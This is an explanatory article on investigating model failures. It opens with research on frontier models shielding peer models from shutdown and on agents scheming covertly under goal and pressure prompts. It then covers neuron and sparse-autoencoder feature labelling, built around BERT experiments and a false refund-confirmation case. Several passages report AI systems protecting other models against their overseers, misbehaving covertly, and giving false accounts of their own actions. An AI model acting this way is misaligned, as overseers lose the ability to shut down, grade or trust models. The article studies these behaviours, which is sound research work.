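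The debate grew after *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reported that models also act to protect other models. In the tests, a model had a routine job, such as grading another model's work, and doing it faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model, at rates of up to 99%. The prompts contained no instruction to do so, only information about past interactions with the other model.

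Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. This directly answers the DeepMind explanation, but it is not entirely convincing, because the default prompts ended with a standard passage that pushed the model to act, even though it didn't describe the goal as important. The supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduces the passage, which told models to keep working until they had nothing left to do, not to end the session before completing the task, and not to wait for permission. The team calls this language "agency-eliciting".

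The follow-up properly tests the objection by including a version without this passage. Another version explicitly instructs models not to protect the peer. A third replaces the peer's files with a customer database that the company also says it no longer needs. If models rescue the database as often as the peer, they may simply be reluctant to lose anything that looks valuable.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tests loyalty to other AI systems in a similar way. It keeps the history of cooperation the same but replaces the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models loyal to other AIs should protect the human less than the AI peer, while models with a general reluctance to harm a trusted colleague should protect both about equally. Across four models, the replication found no significant difference. The main replication used only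 50 runs per condition, and comparisons of that size could miss a difference of 10 percentage points. The result is decent evidence against a large AI-specific effect but little evidence for or against a small one.

According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), some critics suspected that the models knew they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the team had never argued that models have a genuine motivation to preserve their peers. Song told Kahn that the team did not know what caused the behaviour.

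### Choosing prompts that separate the explanations

Before running any tests, an investigator should write down the rival explanations, including mundane ones such as the model not knowing how to comply. The next step is to list possible prompt edits and record what each explanation predicts for each edit. An edit is worth testing if the predictions differ by enough to detect with the planned number of runs. It helps to start from a prompt on which the model fails in perhaps 20% to 80% of runs, so that the failure rate has room to rise or fall.

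If two elements of the prompt might interact, the investigator can test every combination. *SchemeArena* (2026) does this for covert misbehaviour by agents, with four versions of the prompt: no added pressure or goal, pressure alone, a long-term goal alone, and both. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of misbehaviour to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested. Comparing the four versions can show whether pressure matters only when the model has a goal.

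Investigators need to test several wordings of each edit because any one wording may have side effects. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an unreviewed draft, added language about agency and long-term goals to two different prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Misbehaviour fell from 78% to 55% with one prompt and rose from 40% to 50% with the other. The draft describes the additions as the same, but their wording in its appendix differs greatly. The addition that lowered misbehaviour told the model to ignore ethics and pursue its goal at all costs, while the other mostly told it to think about its situation and the long term. The opposite results could therefore come from the surrounding prompts or from the additions. An investigator who tried only one of the two prompts with its addition would have reported a clear effect.

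The results can also depend on the model's settings and the date of the test. In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, more reasoning effort increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2. The original researchers also reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different rates from those they had published, possibly because Google had altered the model. Running the edited and unedited prompts over the same period, in random order, is therefore safer than comparing new results with old ones.

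### From prompt changes to internal mechanisms

A well-controlled prompt change can show that a difference in the input causes a difference in behaviour, but not which components of the model produce that difference. With the clearer instruction, Gemini might comply 100% of the time because it never treats the shutdown as an obstacle to its task, or because it still does but another part of the model outweighs that influence.

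A model's written reasoning is useful evidence for choosing between explanations, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's account of itself can be wrong. Gemini's remarks about finishing its task fit the team's explanation. But when Palisade asked models to explain what they had done, some claimed to have followed an instruction to override the shutdown, although their instructions were to allow it.

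To separate the two possibilities, an investigator could look for a feature that is active when the model resists, check by steering or ablation that it affects resistance, and then measure it under the clearer instruction. If the feature is just as active there, the instruction is probably overriding the influence rather than removing it. If the feature is barely active, the instruction probably acts earlier, though the model could also be representing the obstacle in another way.

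Outsiders can't do this with o3, GPT-5 or Grok 4, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. It would be easier to start with GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which have publicly available weights and showed the behaviour in the peer-preservation study.

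## Labelling neurons from their strongest examples: the BERT experiments

An investigator may find a neuron that is much more active in failing chats than in successful ones. To label it, the investigator can run a reference corpus through the model, sort the sentences by the neuron's activation, read the top ten and name what they have in common.

Labelling a neuron from its strongest examples takes little effort and often gives a clear answer, but the answer may hold only for the corpus those examples came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google Research investigated this problem in BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into lists of numbers for use in other tasks.

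### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The obvious label is "song titles".

In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described 2006 talks about a football stadium, a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940, and a record contract that the band Queen signed in 2010. All three begin with a date, which suggests the label "historical events" or "sentences that start with a date". In a corpus of novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

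The model and the neuron were the same each time. An investigator who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear label and no sign that anything was wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that many other neurons behaved the same way.

### How the annotators tested for patterns

The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

| Corpus | Contents | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
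| QQP | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the model's activity at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this summary, called an embedding, from BERT's final layer. It is a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. They also scored sentences along random directions, using

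$$\text{score}(s)=e_s\cdot v$$

where $e_s$ is the embedding of sentence $s$ and $v$ is the direction. If $v$ has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the score is simply one neuron's activation. A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions.

Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. Two annotators read each set and recorded any property the sentences shared, such as their length or a phrase like "coat of arms". They did not know whether they were reading top or random sentences, but they did know which corpus the sentences came from, which could have influenced the patterns they looked for.

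| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

Sorting by activation clearly brings similar sentences together. Even with so few sets, the 95% confidence interval for neurons is about 61% to 91%, well above the 6% to 31% for random sentences. The patterns annotators found were also stronger for neurons, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for random sets.

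The effect was weakest in the novels, where both annotators found a pattern in three of six neuron sets, two of six random-direction sets and one of six random sets. These samples are too small to tell whether the procedure works badly on fiction or the result was due to chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average seems to rest on very few neurons. Of the 25 neuron sets, 5 were from QQP, 8 from QNLI, 6 from Wiki and 6 from Books, so the annotators can have read examples from all four corpora for at most five neurons.

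### Random directions as a baseline

In the table, the top sentences for random directions were as easy to label as those for neurons, even though nobody trained BERT to use these directions. This suggests that a clear label is weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model, one that training has devoted to a single concept. Given the sample sizes, the true rates for neurons and random directions could still differ by up to about 20 percentage points.

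A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron matters more than any other direction. The label may still be right, because even a random direction can partly line up with something the model represents.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison on image models before BERT existed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The images that scored highest along a random direction resembled each other about as much as those that scored highest for a single neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activity and not in individual neurons. Their evidence was mainly example images, without blinded annotators or counts, so the BERT experiment is a considerably better test of the idea.

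Researchers also use random controls when they train a classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the model's neurons. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, describes a control in which a second classifier learns randomly assigned parts of speech. If the second classifier is nearly as accurate as the first, the first classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about what the neurons encode.

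Features from sparse autoencoders may be easier to label than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable, but it did not include random directions in the comparison.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normally trained autoencoders with others whose directions were forced to stay close to random starting values. One AI model labelled each feature from its top examples, and another used the label to predict which passages would activate the feature. The predictions were 87% accurate for the near-random features and 90% for the normal ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The rest of each constrained autoencoder could still learn, so its features were not purely random. Korznikov and colleagues present the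 result as a criticism of the scoring, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

Tests that intervene on the model may reveal a difference between trained autoencoders and ones with random directions that the labels do not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on GPT-2 in which researchers tried to change the model's answer by editing only a few features. Autoencoders with random directions did much worse at this than normally trained ones.

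### Corpora occupy different regions

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes for the changing labels. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English, and BERT maps different corpora to different parts of its embedding space. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the sentences clustered by corpus. A simple classifier could also distinguish most of the corpora with high accuracy. The highest-scoring Quora question and the highest-scoring sentence from a novel can therefore be far apart in embedding space, even if they activate the neuron equally strongly.

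Combining the corpora before sorting would not solve this. For each neuron, the team compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from different corpora, two corpora at a time. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus. Reading each corpus's top ten separately keeps examples from both.

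### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can represent a concept. A *global concept* becomes more common along some direction from any starting point in the space. A *dataset-level concept* does so only in the region a particular corpus occupies. A *local concept* appears as a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it steadily becomes more common.

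A made-up model with two neurons shows the difference. Each sentence is a point $(x, y)$, and the investigator wants to label the first neuron, whose activation is $x$. All the questions lie close to $y=2$ and all the encyclopedia passages close to $y=8$. Each corpus has 3,000 sentences, with 1,000 at low $x$ (below 3), 1,000 at middle $x$ (3 to 6) and 1,000 at high $x$ (above 6). This table gives the share of sentences in each group that contain a given word or topic:

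| Word or topic | Questions: low, middle, high $x$ | Passages: low, middle, high $x$ | Kind of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "can" | 10%, 20%, 30% | 5%, 10%, 15% | Global |
| Career advice | 5%, 15%, 25% | 2%, 2%, 2% | Dataset-level |
| Song titles | 4%, 0%, 4% | 0%, 0%, 0% | Local |
| Battles | 0%, 0%, 0% | 4%, 0%, 4% | Local |

The song questions form two tight clusters of 40, one around $(1,2)$ and one around $(9,2)$. The passages about battles do the same around $(1,8)$ and $(9,8)$. No other sentence has an activation above 8.

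The top ten questions therefore all come from the cluster at $(9,2)$, and the investigator labels the neuron "song titles". The top ten passages all come from the cluster at $(9,8)$, which leads to the label "battles". Both clusters have an activation of about 9 because the activation depends only on $x$, not on $y$. The only trend that holds in both corpora is the word "can", but it would appear in perhaps three of the top ten questions and one or two of the top ten passages, so a reader could easily miss it.

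The example also shows why random directions can produce clear labels. If the investigator sorts by $0.8x+0.6y$ instead of $x$, the song cluster at $(9,2)$ scores 8.4 and still ranks highest among the questions. The cluster at $(9,8)$ scores 12 and still ranks highest among the passages. Many directions have the same cluster at their far end, so they get the same label.

A real neuron's direction may also line up with several global concepts at once. If it lines up equally with ten, its top ten sentences could include one about each, and a reader would see no pattern even though all ten concepts are present.

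### Whether nearby sentences explain the patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues' second cause is that annotators mostly notice local clusters. If so, the top ten sentences for a neuron should be about as close to each other as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. To test this, the team made one histogram of the similarities among the top ten and another of the similarities between those sentences and their ten nearest neighbours. If bar $b$ has height $p_b$ in the first histogram and $q_b$ in the second, their measure of overlap is

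$$L=\frac{\sum_b \min(p_b,q_b)}{\sum_b \max(p_b,q_b)}$$

A score of 1 means that the histograms are identical, and 0 means that they do not overlap.

The average score was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not (p = 0.0004). The difference had the same sign in all four corpora but was clearly significant in only two. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local similarity. The result shows that the patterns are related to local similarity, but "primarily" seems too strong because the scores do not measure how many of the patterns local similarity accounts for.

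The test also can't distinguish a local cluster from a group of neighbours that share a global concept. The team argues that a global concept would give a neuron the same label in every corpus, so it can't explain a label that changes. This argument is reasonable for neurons like 221, whose label did change.

### The same unusual sentences at the top

Part of the pattern in the Quora questions comes from a small set of odd sentences. The 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons.

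The three questions that appeared in the most top tens all contain doubled quotation marks, and so do the song questions quoted for neuron 221. The label "song titles" may therefore partly reflect unusual punctuation that activates many neurons. An investigator who looked at only one neuron would not notice this, but counting how many other neurons have the same top sentences would make it obvious.

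The labels still changed between corpora whether the team removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions, so these outliers don't fully explain the change.

### Annotators who see too much

The third cause is that people find patterns even in random sets. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of these sets, and only one annotator did in another 38%. Annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they recorded. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

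An investigator who reads the top sentences for several neurons is likely to find a false pattern in at least one set. At the 14% rate, ten sets of random sentences have about a 77% chance of including at least one in which two annotators agree on a pattern. An investigator who works alone and already suspects a cause could easily find false patterns more often.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose a further cause in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Someone who reads only the top examples learns whether they fit the label, but not whether other examples that fit the label also activate the neuron. In their example, a neuron is active only on pictures of cats and dogs, so the labels "pet" and "animal" fit all the top pictures equally well. The investigator discovers that "animal" is too broad only by looking at pictures of bears and monkeys, which don't activate the neuron.

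The two-neuron example has the same problem. The label "song titles" fits all the top ten questions, but half the song questions have an activation of only about 1. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a label on different data from those used to choose it.

### Word frequencies across the whole range

A BERT neuron may have a consistent meaning even if its label changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for trends across all the sentences, not just the top ten. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often a word appeared in each group. They called a neuron–word pair monotonic if the count always rose or always fell from one group to the next. They used 915 words and punctuation marks that appear at least 100 times in every corpus, giving about 703,000 pairs.

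| Corpora in which a pair had to be monotonic | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9%, depending on the corpora |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2%, depending on the corpora |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five groups can come in $5!=120$ orders, and two of these are monotonic, so a random order is monotonic 1.7% of the time. The final figure of 1.9% looks like pure chance by comparison, but 1.7% is the chance for a single corpus. For four corpora in random order, the chance is

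$$\left(\frac{2}{120}\right)^4\approx 0.000008\%$$

At that rate, fewer than one of the 703,000 pairs would be monotonic in all four corpora. The actual number is about 13,000.

That is a low baseline, because it is the rate that would be expected if there were no trends even within a single corpus. A stricter baseline is the rate that would be expected if each corpus had many trends, but they were unrelated across corpora. Multiplying the four single-corpus rates gives 0.5% for this baseline, so the observed 1.9% is nearly four times as high.

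Some of the 1.9% don't fit the definition of a global concept, because the word becomes more common along the neuron in one corpus and less common in another. About 1.6% of the pairs have the same direction in all four corpora, compared with around 0.06% if the directions were also unrelated.

This is good evidence that some directions in BERT have a consistent relationship to words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the study as showing that none of the concepts from individual corpora reflect what the neurons encode, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

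It is less clear that the consistent trends represent concepts. Quotation marks had the most, with monotonic trends for 125 neurons, followed by "can" with 120. Most of the others were common words such as "is", "are" and "was". Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode pervasive concepts such as pronouns and common verbs as global directions. Some neurons may instead respond to sentence length. The test used word counts, and long sentences contain more of most common words, so one such neuron could show monotonic trends for many words.

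Of the pairs that were monotonic in any one corpus, only 6% to 8% were monotonic in all four.

### How far the results apply

The study tested one model, which is very small by current standards, and a few dozen sets of sentences. Two of its four corpora come from Wikipedia. Almost all the evidence concerns the final layer, although the team informally looked at layers 2 and 7 and believes that earlier layers behave similarly. The team used one embedding for each sentence, while investigators of chat models usually look at the activity on individual words, where the patterns could be more or less stable.

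Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test how changing a neuron's activity affects BERT's output. The study therefore shows that labels depend on the corpus, but it does not show how often a wrong label would lead to a wrong account of the model's behaviour. They suggest repeating the work with other models, with individual words and with images.

### Checking a label in the refund case

Suppose a neuron is unusually active when the assistant falsely confirms a refund. In ordinary web text, the ten sentences that activate it most are apologies from airlines, but in the company's support chats they are error messages from the refund tool. A label based on the apologies would suggest that the model is trying to placate the customer, while one based on the error messages would suggest mechanism A, the misread tool error.

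The label from the support chats is the better starting point, because the failures happen there. Even if "tool error" is only a dataset-level concept and doesn't hold in novels or on Wikipedia, it can still be part of a correct explanation of failures in this product. But the investigator shouldn't assume that the neuron means the same thing in the company's coding assistant.

The BERT experiments suggest several ways to catch a bad label:

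| Check | Result that would cast doubt on the label |
|---|---|
| Read the top ten from a separate set of support chats | The pattern disappears or changes |
| Mix in top tens for random directions, without telling the reader | They give equally clear labels |
| Mix in sets of random chats | The reader often finds patterns there too |
| See which other neurons have the same top ten | The same few odd chats appear for many neurons |
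| Measure the neuron on other chats that contain tool errors | It is inactive on most of them |

If a random direction also gets the label "tool error", the neuron may still carry information about tool errors, but many other directions may too, so the investigator has no reason to single out this neuron as the cause. A more direct test would be to switch the neuron off and see whether the false confirmations stop.

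Later labelling methods often use more varied text. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, combines strongly activating passages from chat logs and web pages, and counts how many distinct concepts each neuron seems to respond to. Using both sources makes it less likely that a single corpus determines the label, though neither would contain the error messages of one company's refund tool.

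## Choosing the text and activation range behind a feature label

Bolukbasi and colleagues relied on human annotators, but a sparse autoencoder can have a million features, too many for people to label by hand. Investigators now usually have a language model read the passages that activate a feature and write its label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost at about $200 for a million features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The investigator still has to choose which passages the model reads, and that choice can change the label.

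### How a language model writes and tests a label

Paulo and colleagues followed steps that are now fairly standard:

1. Run a reference corpus through the model under study and record where each feature is active. They used 10 million tokens from a public corpus called RedPajama-v2.
2. Pick activating passages. They picked 40 for each feature, each 32 tokens long.
3. Give these to an *explainer*, a language model that describes what they have in common.
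4. Give the description to a *scorer*, a language model that predicts from it where the feature is active in other text.

There are several ways to score a label. In *simulation*, the scorer uses the label to predict the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In *detection*, the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer is given passages with some words marked and classifies whether the marked words activate the feature. On detection and fuzzing, a random label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

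A label can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the right words, but only 0.43 on detection because the label was too vague about the passages in which those verbs activate the feature.

Researchers use widely different corpora. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists studies that used general web text, chatbot conversations combined with web pages, or physics papers. It lists one study's corpus as unspecified.

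### Confident labels with high error rates

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the labels by simulation. Fewer than 1% scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top-scoring labels more strictly. If $A$ is the set of test passages that activate the neuron and $E$ is the set that fit the label, then

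$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|A|}$$

A label has low precision if the neuron is inactive on many passages that fit the label, and low recall if the neuron activates on many passages that do not fit it.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activity between prompts and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

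The simulation scores had not reflected these errors because each score was based on only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random passages have a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

Paulo and colleagues later found better labels for sparse-autoencoder features than for neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for features and 0.53 for neurons. For Gemma 2 9B, scores were at most 0.76 for features and 0.59 for neurons. Human labels for 100 features scored about the same as labels from large language models, so a better explainer would probably not improve the scores much. But on a test with equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, a score of about 0.75 means the scorer is wrong about a quarter of the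 time.

### Top passages or the whole activation range

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the passages for the explainer. They scored all the labels on the full range of activation, with ten passages from each tenth of the range. The table gives median scores for more than 500 features:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
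| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The embedding score uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the label. Labels written from top passages do better on this score, but it agreed with human ratings much less than fuzzing or detection did. On fuzzing and detection, labels written from the whole activation range do better, though the gaps are small compared with the differences between features.

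The choice can matter far more for a single feature. When the explainer was given top passages, it described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given passages from the whole range, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Top passages worked better for another feature. They produced a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the whole range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

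These two features failed in opposite ways, so it makes sense to show the explainer both kinds of passage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows it up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the nonzero activation range. It also takes the passages for labelling from different articles than the passages for scoring.

Even the passages that activate a unit most show only how it responds to real text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, the most activating word for a BERT neuron produced only about 3% of the activation an artificial input could produce. This gap matters little for explaining real chats, because the artificial inputs did not resemble any words, but it is a reason not to treat a list of top words as a full account of what a neuron encodes.

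### How the corpus changes feature labels

Some features can go unlabeled because they never activate on the chosen corpus. In a Gemma autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2. With the Pile, a mixed collection that includes code, books and academic writing, 1% never activated.

Among active features, the choice of corpus hardly affected the scores, with median detection at 0.74 for RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 for the Pile. The similar medians are reassuring about average label quality, but they don't show that a feature gets the same label from both corpora. Both corpora are also broad mixtures, so comparing them doesn't test the move an investigator has to make from general text to one company's support chats.

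Some features remain useful across very different texts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for features that were active more often on toxic text than on clean text, and found that some chosen using English text also worked in other languages. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found some features that helped identify machine-written text in every domain and others that helped only in particular domains.

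Small changes in wording are a weaker test of stability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that features that detected whether a question was answerable were not sensitive to five variations of the prompt template, but all five used questions from the same dataset.

A short label can also hide differences in context. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed labels that people had written for several hundred features. Several features were labelled "plural nouns", although the annotators had noted that some were active in algebra and others in scientific text. Identifying one feature in the collection takes 9.50 bits, and its label supplies 6.65 on average. The remaining uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85}\approx 7$).

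Investigators who use published labels should check the evidence for them. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features in Neuronpedia, a public database. Three had no activation records, and the top passages for the fourth did not clearly fit its description.

A label also applies only to the autoencoder that produced the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one comparison, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. An investigator therefore can't assume that a feature labeled in one autoencoder has a counterpart in another.

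General text may not reveal the misbehaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied small models with planted quirks, using prompts unrelated to those quirks. The sparse-autoencoder results were so noisy that the researchers left them out of their main findings. This is a good reason to include incident transcripts when labelling features.

### Passage length

Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in passage length made little difference to the scores. However, they expected their 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text. In the refund case, the tool error might come several hundred tokens before the false confirmation, in which case the passage given to the explainer would not include it.

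In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) shortened passages that activated a feature to ten tokens on either side of the active token. Many features were no longer active on the shortened passages. For those features, an explainer working from the shortened passages would be describing text that doesn't activate the feature.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a different kind of autoencoder, with one activation for each whole 128-token passage. The paper instructs the explainer to describe the topic, style or intent and to ignore individual trigger words. These instructions suit a feature for an argumentative conversation better than a feature for the word "refund", so passage length partly determines what kind of meaning the label can express.

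### Contrast passages

Most features are active in less than 0.1% of a corpus, so random inactive passages usually have nothing to do with the label. They can show that a feature isn't active on everything, but they rarely show whether it responds to "refund" everywhere or only after an error message. To tell these two cases apart, the scorer needs passages about refunds that don't activate the feature.

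Passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled can provide harder contrasts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 of these for each feature, along with 50 random inactive passages. It also has two language models swap the roles of explainer and scorer, so that the results don't depend on a single pairing.

Tian and colleagues instead had a language model write ten new passages resembling each feature's activating examples, then tested whether these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of their new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

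These results are much better than those of Huang and colleagues, but they apply only to a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with too few activating passages and those that were often inactive on their own shortened passages. This removed 79% of their sample and may have favoured simpler features. They also didn't test the labels directly. In early trials, adding automated labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

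### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature responds to several unrelated things, a single label will either omit some of them or become vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

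The test compared the neuron's activity on passages generated to fit each description with its activity on control text. The score is the probability that a fitting passage activates the neuron more than a control passage does. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a single GPT-4 label.

However, taking the best of five also raises the scores of bad descriptions. When the researchers assigned descriptions to neurons at random, the best of five scored 0.65 and the average over all five was 0.52. The real descriptions averaged 0.65 over all five, about the same as the single label. The method probably finds at least one good description for many neurons, but a user can't assume that all five are right.

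PRISM did not clearly help with sparse-autoencoder features. Its best descriptions scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, the same as another method's, and 0.54 on a Gemma autoencoder, where the other method scored 0.58. PRISM uses only the top 1% of activations, and the PRISM paper acknowledges that the descriptions depend on the corpus.

*SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, then tests and revises them. This seems better suited to an investigation than producing a fixed number of descriptions, because the agent can look for passages that would prove an explanation wrong.

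### Neurons tied to a particular next word

Some researchers argue that the corpus problem is smaller for certain neurons. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied *next-token neurons*, which raise the probability of a particular next word. They found them with the score

$$s_i=\max_t\; w_i\cdot e_t$$

where $w_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the model's activity when it is active, and $e_t$ is the model's vector for token $t$. A high score means that the neuron strongly promotes one token. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so changing the reference corpus can't change the result.

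Neo and colleagues also argue that a mixed corpus makes a misleading label less likely. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. In all 50 cases they tabulated, the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and in 36 they came from four or more.

This is a reasonable argument for next-token neurons, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. A set of 20 prompts could include some from each of four datasets and still take 17 from one. Neo and colleagues did not label each neuron separately on each dataset, which would be a more direct test. They also acknowledge that the top prompts could all come from one kind of text and that they didn't study weaker activations.

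Knowing which word a neuron promotes also doesn't explain why the neuron is active. Neo and colleagues found two components that activate the same neuron for "number", one in phrases like "number one" and the other in phrases like "account number". Similarly, a neuron that promotes "confirmed" might be active in all the false refund confirmations, even if different mechanisms produced them.

### A feature that seems to be about refunds

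Suppose the investigator takes 10,000 passages from the company's incident logs, and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly all concern refunds, so the explainer labels it "refunds". But only 300 of the 1,000 activating passages concern refunds, and another 100 passages about refunds don't activate the feature.

The label's precision is 300/400, or 75%, and its recall is 300/1,000, or 30%. On the top 20 alone, its recall would be 100%. That is not a coincidence, because if activation strength were unrelated to refunds, the chance that all of the top 20 would involve refunds would be $0.3^{20}$, or about 1 in 30 billion. The label describes the strongest activations correctly but misses most of the others.

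The investigator then reads the other 700 activating passages and finds that most report a completed action, such as a changed address or a cancelled order. The label "an action reported as complete" fits 900 of the 1,000 activating passages and 300 of the inactive ones. Its precision is also 75%, but its recall is 90%.

A detection test could favour either label, depending on which passages it uses. In this table, activating and inactive passages count equally. The top 20 passages all report a completed refund, and so do 10 of the 100 inactive passages about refunds.

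| Passages in the test | "Refunds" | "An action reported as complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20, random inactive passages | 99% | 98% |
| Whole activation range, random inactive passages | 64% | 93% |
| Whole activation range, inactive passages about refunds | 15% | 90% |

The older test with five top and five random passages would probably miss the problem too. The "refunds" label is wrong on 800 of the 10,000 passages, so there is a 66% chance ($0.92^5$) that it is right on all five random passages.

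With the narrow label, the investigator would look for something specific to refunds, while the broader label gives them a reason to check whether the assistant also falsely confirms address changes and cancellations. If it does, the failure affects more conversations than the company thought.

### Labelling a feature on general text and incident transcripts

An investigator could combine these checks as follows:

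1. Record the model version, layer and autoencoder, and don't reuse a label from a different autoencoder.
2. Collect a mixed general corpus and a set of incident transcripts, along with successful chats from the same logs.
3. Divide each collection into separate parts for labelling and scoring. Keep each conversation in one part.
4. Run the full conversations before cutting out passages. Then rerun the shortened passages, and lengthen them if the feature is no longer active on at least 90% of them.
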